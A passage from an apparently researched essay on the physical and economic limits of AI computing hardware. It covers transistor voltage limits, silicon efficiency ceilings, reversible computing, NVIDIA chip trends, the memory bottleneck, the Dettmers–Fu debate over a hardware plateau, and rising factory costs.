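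Voltages stopped falling because of how a transistor turns off. Its gate raises an energy barrier between two terminals, but the electrons have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to get over. The current that leaks past falls by a factor of e for each *kT*/*q* of extra barrier, where *q* is the charge of an electron. A tenfold cut in leakage therefore takes at least

(*kT*/*q*) ln 10 ≈ 60 millivolts

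at 300 K, and about 74 millivolts in a chip at 100 °C. To make the "off" current 10,000 times smaller than the current at the point where the transistor starts to conduct, the gate needs at least 240 millivolts. It needs still more to turn the transistor fully on.

Engineers disagree about how far the supply voltage could fall from today's level of about 0.7 volts. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects the main estimates. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips from paired transistors.) In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would then be at most four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved. In one group of circuit studies, energy per operation is lowest at about 0.2 volts. Another estimate puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts: 0.2 to limit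 leakage and 0.3 to drive enough current. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, a drop to 0.5 volts would cut energy use about twofold, and a drop to 0.2 volts about twelvefold.

The 60-millivolt rule applies to transistors that work by raising a barrier against warm electrons, not to computing in general. Partly to get around this limit, researchers have built other switches, such as transistors whose electrons tunnel through the barrier, but none has replaced the standard kind.

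### Leakage, heat and distance

Electrons also leak through the insulating layer under a transistor's gate, which is now so thin, only a few atoms, that some of them cross it by quantum tunnelling. Around 2000, this looked like the next limit on shrinking transistors. Leakage had grown from about 0.01% of switching power to about 10% as features shrank from 1,000 to 100 nanometres, and the industry's roadmap expected it to dominate power use within a decade.

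That did not happen, largely because manufacturers changed the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, the channel stands up as a thin fin and the gate wraps around it, so the gate controls the channel much better. Ho and colleagues illustrate the effect with the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2022, which has 80 billion transistors and draws 700 watts. The chip would waste 520 watts before doing any work if its transistors leaked as much as the older flat ones typically did, but only about a hundredth of a watt at the leakage measured in one FinFET.

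Heat removal limits how many operations can be done in a given space, but that limit has risen considerably. NVIDIA's Rubin gives off twelve times as much heat as the 150-watt chip that Intel abandoned, and NVIDIA cools it with water that enters at 45 °C. Intel's chip was unacceptable in a fan-cooled desktop computer, but data centre owners will pay for water cooling.

The speed of light limits how fast data can move in any device. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and light travels 16 centimetres in one cycle. The chip is less than three centimetres across, but signals in its thin wires move far more slowly than light, so most data cannot cross it in one cycle. A message to a machine 100 metres away takes at least 600 cycles.

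According to Markov, the tightest general limit on computing comes from distance. In *t* steps, a signal on a flat surface can reach about *t*² processors, and each of them can do at most *t* operations. A calculation that combines all their work can therefore include only about *t*³ operations, even with unlimited processors. This seriously limits programs whose steps depend closely on one another. It barely limits the total amount of computation in AI training, because a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need at least 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> steps, or half a second at a billion steps a second. The main difficulty in training is moving the data.

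### How far silicon can still go

Ho and colleagues combined these limits to estimate the most operations per joule that conventional chips could ever perform. They added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. They left out leakage, which they expect to stay small as long as the voltage isn't too low. They chose a range for each quantity from the literature or from existing chips.

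| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per cm |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure of 30 transistors comes from a bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at any one time. The upper figure assumes that every transistor switches and allows for ten times as much circuitry to control the work.

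A simulation that repeatedly drew values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule at 4-bit precision. That is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, assuming a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. Even at the central estimate, each operation would use about 74,000 times the thermodynamic limit of *kT* ln 2, so silicon would stop improving long before it reached that limit.

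Much of the room for improvement depends on the wires. At the middle of each range, wire energy falls about 130-fold from today's level: eightfold from lower voltage, fivefold from shorter wires and threefold from lower capacitance. But in the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, by 2037 voltage falls only to 0.6 volts, the spacing of transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres, and capacitance doesn't change. Together these changes would make the wires about 1.7 times as efficient. The estimate of 207 therefore describes what known physics permits, and nobody has a plan to achieve most of it.

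Frank's 2023 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, are more pessimistic, putting conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their limits. But Frank counts the energy of a single logic signal, whereas Ho and colleagues count that of a whole arithmetic operation, which can also use less energy if it needs fewer transistors and shorter wires. If Frank is right about the devices, most of the remaining gain would have to come from better chip design.

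Ho and colleagues also exclude by definition several ways around their ceiling, including analogue circuits, optical wiring, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside the memory. The ceiling therefore applies only to the present kind of chip.

### Limits that engineers got around

Earlier physical limits on chips also had exceptions, and engineers often found them. Markov gives the example of the light that prints circuits onto silicon. A lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than half the light's wavelength. Even with the best lenses, the 193-nanometre lasers of the 2000s should not have been able to print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. But manufacturers used the same lasers for chip generations labelled 45, 22 and eventually 14 nanometres, by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right and by exposing the same layer several times.

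The forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argues more generally that claimed limits on shrinking often fall well short of what theory allows. Markov's own review supports a less one-sided lesson, because forecasters have also overlooked limits. The industry once expected processors to run at 10 GHz at the 45-nanometre generation, but in practice they ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

Markov more usefully distinguishes tight limits, which real machines can approach, from loose ones, which they can't. The physicists Seth Lloyd and Lawrence Krauss calculated how much computing matter and energy could perform under any technology, and by Markov's account their results would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 and 600 years respectively. These limits are too loose to constrain any computer that people might build. In 2014 the industry's roadmap projected only another 10 to 20 years of Moore's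 law, but it combined economic judgements with the physics.

### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle get below it. Landauer doubted that this would help, since the unwanted results would eventually fill the memory. His colleague Charles Bennett solved this by having the computer calculate a result, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its original blank state without erasing anything.

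Such a computer also has to avoid the *CV*² loss, which is far larger. It can do so by charging its circuits gradually, a method known as adiabatic switching. If the voltage rises over a time *t* that is long compared with *RC*, where *R* is the resistance, the heat from charging is about

(*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²

so charging ten times more slowly wastes a tenth as much. An oscillating circuit called a resonator then takes most of the energy back and uses it for the next cycle, as a pendulum does.

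Frank argues that reversible computing is the only way to keep improving the efficiency of general-purpose computing indefinitely. He says any technology that erases bits will run into the Landauer limit and the practical limits above it, so replacing silicon with another such technology would improve efficiency by only a modest factor. His conclusion follows from the physics if the goal is indefinite improvement, but it doesn't show that reversible machines will be worth building soon.

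Researchers have measured superconducting circuits that release less heat per device than the Landauer limit allows for erasure. Frank and a student simulated ordinary silicon circuits that lost only about 0.001% of their signal energy per cycle. Ralph Merkle and colleagues designed a mechanical logic gate that would use 74,000 times less energy than the limit, but no factory can build its atomically precise parts. Markov objected that the superconducting circuits had apparently failed to scale up and were no more practical than other refrigerated machines.

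The main drawback is speed. Hannah Earley, a founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. Strictly, that applies to energy per second, since the chip also does half the work. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed, using half the power.

Buying a second chip to halve the electricity bill would lose money at present prices. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000, so the second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500. The purchase could make sense if chips become much cheaper, or if a company has chips but cannot get enough power. Frank himself wrote that adiabatic silicon was probably too slow to be economical in the near term without cheaper transistors that leak less. Leakage matters because a slower circuit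 leaks for longer during each operation.

Vaire has since built a test chip called Ice River with Frank's help (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that early tests suggested the chip could halve the electricity needed for many computations, though nobody had verified this independently. When Vaire tested it in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip on the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. That saving equals about one year of ordinary progress, since the energy efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware usually improves by 40% a year (Epoch AI, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024).

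Ice River was also a modest test. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic to simple parts such as adders. Vaire aims for competitive speed, power and size with a second chip. In its entry for the AI Infra Summit, it promises a path to production chips "this decade", and on its website it says it believes all computation will be reversible within 15 years. The first test shows that energy recovery works in ordinary silicon, but it is much too early to tell whether the technique can compete with a chip like Rubin.

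### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a ninetieth of the power one Rubin chip uses, so matter at body temperature can produce human intelligence with very little power. Physical limits on computing therefore can't rule out human-level AI in principle, unless the brain does something no machine could copy.

Comparing the brain with a chip requires an estimate of how much computing the brain does. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 best guess of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second. Carlsmith's estimates from the brain's known mechanisms ran from about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. He gave a probability below 10% that matching the brain would take more than 10<sup>21</sup>. The table compares these figures with Rubin's 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> 4-bit operations per joule.

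| Brain's equivalent (FLOP per second) | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Brain's efficiency relative to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1/39 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.6 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 260 times |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.6 million times |

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, a single Rubin chip already performs more operations a second than a brain, and at 4-bit precision it is not far behind in efficiency. If the brain performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, conventional silicon would match its efficiency only at about the ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate. The figure in the last row is close to impossible, since 20 watts at body temperature allows at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second, or about seven per operation. Unless the brain computes reversibly, it can hardly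 perform more operations than that row assumes.

So the range supports the claim that computers fast enough for human-level AI are physically possible, and may already exist. But Carlsmith's estimates assume that the right software is available, and they cover the computing needed to run a mind rather than train one. Forecasts of AI dates based on the brain therefore need further assumptions.

They also count calculations and leave out memory. The brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each took one byte to describe, they would fill the memory of about 350 Rubin chips, which together draw as much power as 30,000 brains. The brain stores information where it processes it, whereas a chip spends much of its energy fetching data from elsewhere. A machine could match the brain in operations per second and still store and fetch data far less efficiently.

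### From ceilings to dates

When chips will reach the physical ceiling depends on how fast they improve. At 16-bit precision, Rubin's efficiency is about 130 times below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling. At Epoch AI's rate of 40% a year, chips would close that gap around 2041, or between about 2036 and 2045 for one standard deviation either way. But at the same precision, Rubin is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 was four years earlier. At that pace, chips would take more than forty years to reach the ceiling, though buyers would probably consider such slow progress a plateau already.

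Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that AI chips of the present type would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 32-bit precision. It assumed that transistors cannot shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. Rubin reached 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> in 2026, before the forecast period began, so the lower end of the range was too low, though the upper end remains possible. Rubin also packages two large pieces of silicon as one chip, which raises the speed per chip without shrinking the transistors.

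The date for reaching the Landauer limit is more certain but less useful. At 40% growth a year, chips that erase information would reach it around 2070. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives similar estimates of the room left, about a hundredfold gain for the present kind of chip and about a millionfold in total before the limit. Growth at the present rate can't continue past the 2070s without reversible computing.

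Given a rate of growth, physical limits therefore set a latest date for a plateau, but not an earliest one. Progress could stop sooner if buyers won't pay for the next hundredfold improvement, as Cegłowski argued would happen. If silicon reached the central ceiling, the chips in a 100-megawatt data centre could do about 240 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Rubin chips using the same power.

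## What measurements of chips show

Some measures of computing stalled about twenty years ago, but others are growing as fast as ever. The table lists the main measures. Its rows for AI chips compare the A100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2020, with Rubin, using the company's published specifications.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed, desktop processors | 1993–2004 | 45% | 1.9 years |
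| Clock speed, desktop processors | 2004–2024 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| On-chip memory cells per unit of area | 2020–2025 | 4% | 19 years |
| 16-bit operations per joule, AI chips | 2020–2026 | 19% | 4 years |
| Transistors per piece of silicon, AI chips | 2020–2026 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Memory bandwidth, AI chips | 2020–2026 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
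| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 150% | 9 months |

Clock speed shows the clearest plateau. Intel's first Pentium ran at 66 MHz in 1993, and a Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts. Once voltages stopped falling, heat limited further increases in clock speed.

Growth in transistor density has slowed but not stopped. NVIDIA's A100 has 54 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon, which is close to the largest piece that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Rubin has 336 billion on two pieces of about that size, or 168 billion each. Density therefore tripled in six years, while Moore's law would have predicted an eightfold increase. The transistor count per package rose sixfold, nearly Moore's pace, but only because NVIDIA used twice as much silicon.

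Memory cells on processor chips have hardly shrunk since 2020. A processor keeps the data it is about to use in static memory, or SRAM, which normally takes six transistors per bit. TSMC, which manufactures NVIDIA's chips, used a cell of 0.021 square micrometres in its leading 2020 process. The cell was the same size in the main version of its next process, three years later, and is about 0.0175 square micrometres in the process that entered volume production at the end of 2025. The transistors that do the calculating shrank faster, so designers must either give memory a growing share of the chip or accept less memory for each calculation.

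Most of an AI chip's data sits in separate memory stacks beside the processor, and bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read them. In a 2023 survey of AI hardware, Epoch AI found that bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Chip makers have since invested heavily in bandwidth. The later version of the A100 reads 2 terabytes a second from five stacks, and Rubin reads 22 terabytes a second from eight. Most of that elevenfold gain came from faster stacks rather than additional ones. The gain has also been expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts memory at nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips in May 2026.

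### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* is the most direct test of whether AI hardware has plateaued. It covers 24 AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025, weights each by what buyers spent on it, and adjusts for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is no slower than the rate the 2023 survey found, a doubling every 2.1 years, or about 39% a year.

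Performance per dollar grew in bursts. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, when most buyers were still getting the H100. It then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and the GB300. The first eighteen months alone would have looked like a plateau, and twelve quarters with one big jump are a weak basis for a long forecast.

Epoch AI scores each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. Even on this measure, the GB300 scores 2.33 times as high per dollar as the H100 did at its 2025 price, and 37 times as high as the P100 of 2016.

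Part of the GB300's advantage still comes from low precision. According to DataCenterNews, NVIDIA made its 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the GB200's but left its 16-bit speed unchanged. At 16 bits the GB300 would score about 1.55. Two analyses by the research firm SemiAnalysis allow a rough check. A summary of *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) puts the full cost of owning a GB200 at 1.6 times that of an H100, and *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gives Blackwell a 153% advantage in 16-bit speed, which makes it 2.53 times as fast. Dividing 2.53 by 1.6 gives about 1.6, close to the GB300's 1.55.

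Prices also include profit, which can change without any change in technology. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own use, scores 5.88 times as high as the H100 on performance per dollar. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, while the H100's price includes NVIDIA's large margin. Stronger competition could raise performance per dollar for a few years even if chips did not improve.

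### Where NVIDIA's gains came from

Between 2020 and 2026 the peak speed of NVIDIA's leading chip rose 112-fold, if each chip is credited with its fastest floating-point format. That format used 16 bits on the A100, 8 on the H100, and 4 on Blackwell and Rubin. The gain splits into factors, because a chip's peak speed equals

(peak speed ÷ 16-bit speed) × pieces of silicon × watts per piece × 16-bit operations per joule

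The first factor measures how much the chip gains from low-precision arithmetic, and the last reflects better transistors and circuit design. The table shows how much each factor grew from one generation to the next, with the GB200 representing Blackwell.

| Source of gain | A100 to H100 | H100 to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin | A100 to Rubin | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 3.1 |
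| Pieces of silicon | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Power per piece | 1.75 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 2.85 | 1.5 |
| Peak speed | 6.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 112 | 6.8 |

Low precision supplied almost half of the 6.8 doublings, and it is the source closest to running out. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave only one bit per number. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, as Ho and colleagues assumed, a chip could in principle do 4-bit arithmetic 16 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin does it 8.75 times as fast, so designers may still gain a little at 4 bits, but less than a factor of two.

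NVIDIA can add silicon to each package several more times, and in 2025 it announced a version of Rubin with four large pieces in one package. But each piece costs money to make, so adding pieces raises speed per package much more than speed per dollar. Similarly, raising the power helps buyers who want the fastest possible chip, but not those whose data centres have a fixed supply of electricity.

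Physical estimates suggest that transistors and circuits can keep improving for many years, with each improvement saving energy. But progress has slowed. The gain in 16-bit operations per joule fell from 1.8 times to 1.5 times to 1.07 times over the three steps. The last figure probably understates the possible gain, since NVIDIA devoted much of Rubin's silicon to 4-bit arithmetic and could have made a better 16-bit chip. At 4 bits, Rubin does 2.3 times as many operations per joule as Blackwell, though buyers who need 16-bit arithmetic gain little efficiency.

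AI chips have kept up their pace much as Ge and colleagues described, with a new kind of improvement taking over whenever an old one weakened. This pattern gives less assurance about progress in the 2030s than a steady improvement in transistors would.

### The memory bottleneck

Peak speed counts for little if the processor spends its time waiting for data. Engineers estimate what a program can actually achieve with the roofline formula:

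attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte means how many calculations the program does with each byte it reads from memory.

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has 60 billion weights of one byte each, an H100 chip running it must read all 60 gigabytes for every token and do two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition.

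- At 3.35 terabytes a second, reading the weights takes 18 milliseconds.
- At the H100's 8-bit peak of 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds.

The chip therefore produces about 56 tokens a second and runs at 0.3% of its peak speed. A processor a hundred times faster would not noticeably increase the number of tokens per second.

Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token, so with 30 users it does 60 operations per byte and reaches 10% of its peak. In this example, it needs 295 users to reach the peak. The same calculation for other chips shows how the bottleneck has changed.

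| | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Peak speed (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) | 0.31 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 2 | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 153 | 591 | 1,250 | 1,591 |
| Users needed to reach the peak | 153 | 295 | 313 | 398 |

Lower-precision numbers take up fewer bytes, so the same bandwidth delivers more of them, as SemiAnalysis pointed out about Blackwell. Allowing for this, the number of users needed has grown by a factor of 2.6 in six years, and most of that growth came with the H100. Comparisons that ignore the smaller numbers often make the bottleneck look worse. For example, *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the investment firm Wing VC, compares a gain of at least 56-fold in low-precision speed between the A100 and Rubin with an 11-fold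 gain in bandwidth.

The calculation leaves out the memory taken up by each user's conversation, which the chip has to read separately for each user. It also doesn't account for the many large models that are "mixtures of experts", which use only a few of their parts for any one token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so keeping every expert busy takes about 32 times as many users.

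A single chip cannot hold that many conversations, so NVIDIA connected 72 chips so closely that they behave almost like one. Each chip stores a few experts and runs them for all the rack's users. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes an open benchmark that measures such systems continuously. A summary of the results on SemiWiki, a forum for chip engineers, reports that Blackwell racks produce 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100's generation, depending on how quickly each user wants an answer. NVIDIA claims up to 35 times for the GB300.

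These figures are far above the 2.33 that Epoch AI found for the GB300, because they depend on memory and connections as much as on arithmetic. This bottleneck affects training less. Training applies the same weights to many tokens at once, so the processor does thousands of operations for each byte it reads.

### Dettmers's case for an imminent plateau

The memory bottleneck is central to the best-known recent argument that AI hardware has little room left to improve, Tim Dettmers's essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods of running models at low precision. He says his work on which formats are most efficient later shaped the Blackwell chips. The essay starts from the claim that "computation is physical".

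He argues that a useful calculation has to bring distant information together and then combine it. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient, but the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. He points to caches, the small stores of memory inside a processor. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data sits farther away. He says one could easily build a chip that performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

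He then makes three claims about hardware:

1. The performance per cost of graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip NVIDIA sells for AI, peaked around 2018.
2. Later gains came from one-off features: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers (tensor cores), high-bandwidth memory, faster data transfer within the chip, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Below 4 bits, designers can only trade memory savings against speed.
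3. Better arrangements of whole racks and data centres still help, but will run out in 2026 or 2027.

The forecast also depends on the premise that each equal step in AI performance takes exponentially more computing. Better chips used to supply the increase at roughly constant cost. Now developers have to spend more to get it, and Dettmers expects them to have "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further scaling becomes physically infeasible.

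The first claim is wrong if he means it literally. NVIDIA's V100, its leading chip in 2018, already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory. It did 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations a second and cost roughly $10,000 at launch, or about $13,000 in 2025 dollars. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300, which is 20 times as fast at the same precision. The GB300 therefore does about six times as many 16-bit operations per dollar.

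But six times in eight years is a doubling about every three years, much slower than the headline trend. This gives real support to the second claim and to the split above, in which low precision provided nearly half the doublings since 2020. Dettmers is a leading expert on number formats, so his judgement that 4 bits is about the limit deserves weight. Even if he is right, chips could still improve in other ways. He expects better memory and packaging, both of which contributed a great deal to Blackwell and Rubin.

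His account of what drove past scaling is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Better hardware therefore contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would still grow 43-fold in three years, compared with 125-fold on the present trend.

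### Fu's reply

A week after the essay, Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, replied with "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He accepts that hardware has limits but thinks developers are far from reaching them. His main evidence, from Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), is low utilisation, meaning that real programs achieve a small share of a chip's peak speed. Recent training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reached about 20%, and programs that run finished models often stayed below 10%.

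Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware. A model released today was trained on chips bought a year or two ago, so it doesn't show what the newest clusters of 100,000 chips or more can do. HumanX's *Building for Compute That Doesn't Exist Yet But Almost Does* quotes him as expecting "up to two orders of magnitude" more compute than current models had. The page lists clusters 10 times larger, chips 2 to 3 times faster and a threefold gain in efficiency, which multiply to a factor of 60 to 90.

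The lag does exist. In Epoch AI's sales figures, buyers spent nothing on Blackwell until the last quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025 they had bought 3.4 million Blackwell chips (Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s). Most models used in 2025, including those Dettmers found disappointing, must have been trained on older hardware.

We can calculate how much bigger the next models could be. The largest training run that Epoch AI could identify, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Suppose its owner, SpaceXAI, used all of it for one run of 100 days.

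| Data centre | At 20% utilisation | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, in 2026 | 5 times Grok 4 | 10 times |
| Meta's Hyperion, as planned for January 2028 | 13 times | 25 times |

Training in 4-bit arithmetic might add another factor of two or more. Fu's hundredfold increase is therefore plausible for a typical 2025 model, but not for the largest one, at least before 2028. Owners also need their chips to serve customers, so few would devote a whole site to one training run. Leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use, so runs larger than Grok 4's may already have happened.

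Higher utilisation can contribute only so much to long-term progress, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Raising it from 20% to 40% would give a one-time doubling of what a chip achieves, and at the recent rate chips themselves improve that much in 1.7 years. Some of the gain in utilisation also comes routinely as engineers learn to use a new chip. According to the summary of SemiAnalysis's training benchmarks, the improvement from software alone is 34% to 57% in a new design's first year.

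The memory bottleneck partly explains the low figures for running models. By the roofline calculation, an H100 serving 20 users can reach only 7% of its peak, however well engineers write the software. They can raise that limit by serving more users on each chip, connecting more chips or changing the model. The first two are the rack-level improvements that Dettmers expects to run out. Fu has found real unused capacity, but using it would bring the same sort of one-off gain that he and Dettmers disagree about.

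The two men debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where Dettmers stressed the movement of data and Fu stressed unused capacity. Both can be right for the next two or three years. AI could keep advancing on the unused capacity while chips improve little, and Dettmers's limits would matter more once developers had used that capacity up.

### The evidence from 2026

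Nothing measured in 2026 looks like a plateau yet. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Google's chips alone, shipped by its partner Broadcom, added the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

The memory bottleneck has eased as well. Epoch AI created an index of how well chips run AI agents, which need a lot of memory because they work through long tasks. The index covers memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. The world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while 8-bit computing power alone grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. This is evidence against the view that data movement has already stopped progress, though Dettmers allowed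 for rack-level gains until 2026 or 2027.

Models have also kept improving. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 166 in September 2026, nine months after the essay. These gains are evidence against a general stall, but they don't settle the dispute over hardware, because better training methods could have produced much of the improvement.

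Dettmers forecasts that scaling will become physically infeasible by the end of 2027, and it's too early to call that wrong. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity due by then is already under construction. Meta's Hyperion should have about 2.5 times the computing power of Colossus 2 by January 2028. For Dettmers to be right, projects like this would have to fail or stand idle. That could happen if the money ran out, but the limit would then be financial rather than physical.

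Dettmers has made similar forecasts before. In a 2015 essay he argued that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, was "nowhere near", partly because he estimated that the brain performs about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. In the early 2020s, while still a doctoral student, he argued that the tools for making chips were very close to their physical limits. Since the A100 chip of 2020, transistor density has tripled and 16-bit speed per chip has risen 13-fold. Colossus 2 has a peak of about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> 16-bit operations a second, more than his figure for a whole brain. His estimate was for usable speed, not peak speed, so he could fairly reply that no machine has reached it in practice.

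He was much too pessimistic about what engineers could build, even though most of the obstacles he named were real. Engineers overcame them with more silicon, more power and far more chips, all of which cost money.

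## What continued growth costs

For decades, the falling price of transistors outweighed the rising cost of factories, but the price decline slowed sharply around 2012. Since then, AI companies have gotten much of their extra computing by spending more.

### Factories, machines and researchers

Rock's law holds that the price of a leading chip factory doubles every four years, but since the mid-1990s it has doubled only every seven or eight. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion then and costs roughly $20 billion to $30 billion now, while Rock's law would predict about $270 billion. In 2024, for example, TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or about $22 billion each.

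The price of the machines that print circuits onto silicon has risen much faster. Khan and Mann's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) puts the price of one at $450,000 in 1979 and $123 million in 2019. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind needed for the most advanced chips, and its newest model costs more than $350 million.

Costs like these favour manufacturers with enormous sales. Suppose a $20 billion factory makes 30,000 wafers a month (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips), and its owner spreads the cost over five years. The factory alone then adds about $11,000 to the cost of each wafer, before staff, materials or research. Around 2001 some 25 companies made chips of the most advanced generation, but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, abandoning a 7-nanometre process because the investment no longer looked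 worthwhile. Cegłowski predicted this kind of decision, but it didn't stop the industry, because customers such as AMD moved to TSMC.

The research needed has also grown. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wage of a skilled worker. Moore's law held at about the same rate from 1971 to 2014, but the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose 18-fold. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the rate of progress, a fall of 6.8% a year. At that pace, the industry must double its research effort every ten years to keep chips improving at the same rate.

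It's hard to say how much of that research was for Moore's law, since chip companies also work on products that have nothing to do with smaller transistors. But the trend is too large for that other work to explain all of it. The trend also doesn't mean progress must stop, because a growing market can pay for more researchers, as it did for more than forty years.

### The price of a transistor

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of finished silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. Each new generation raises both numbers, and the transistor gets cheaper only if density rises faster than cost.

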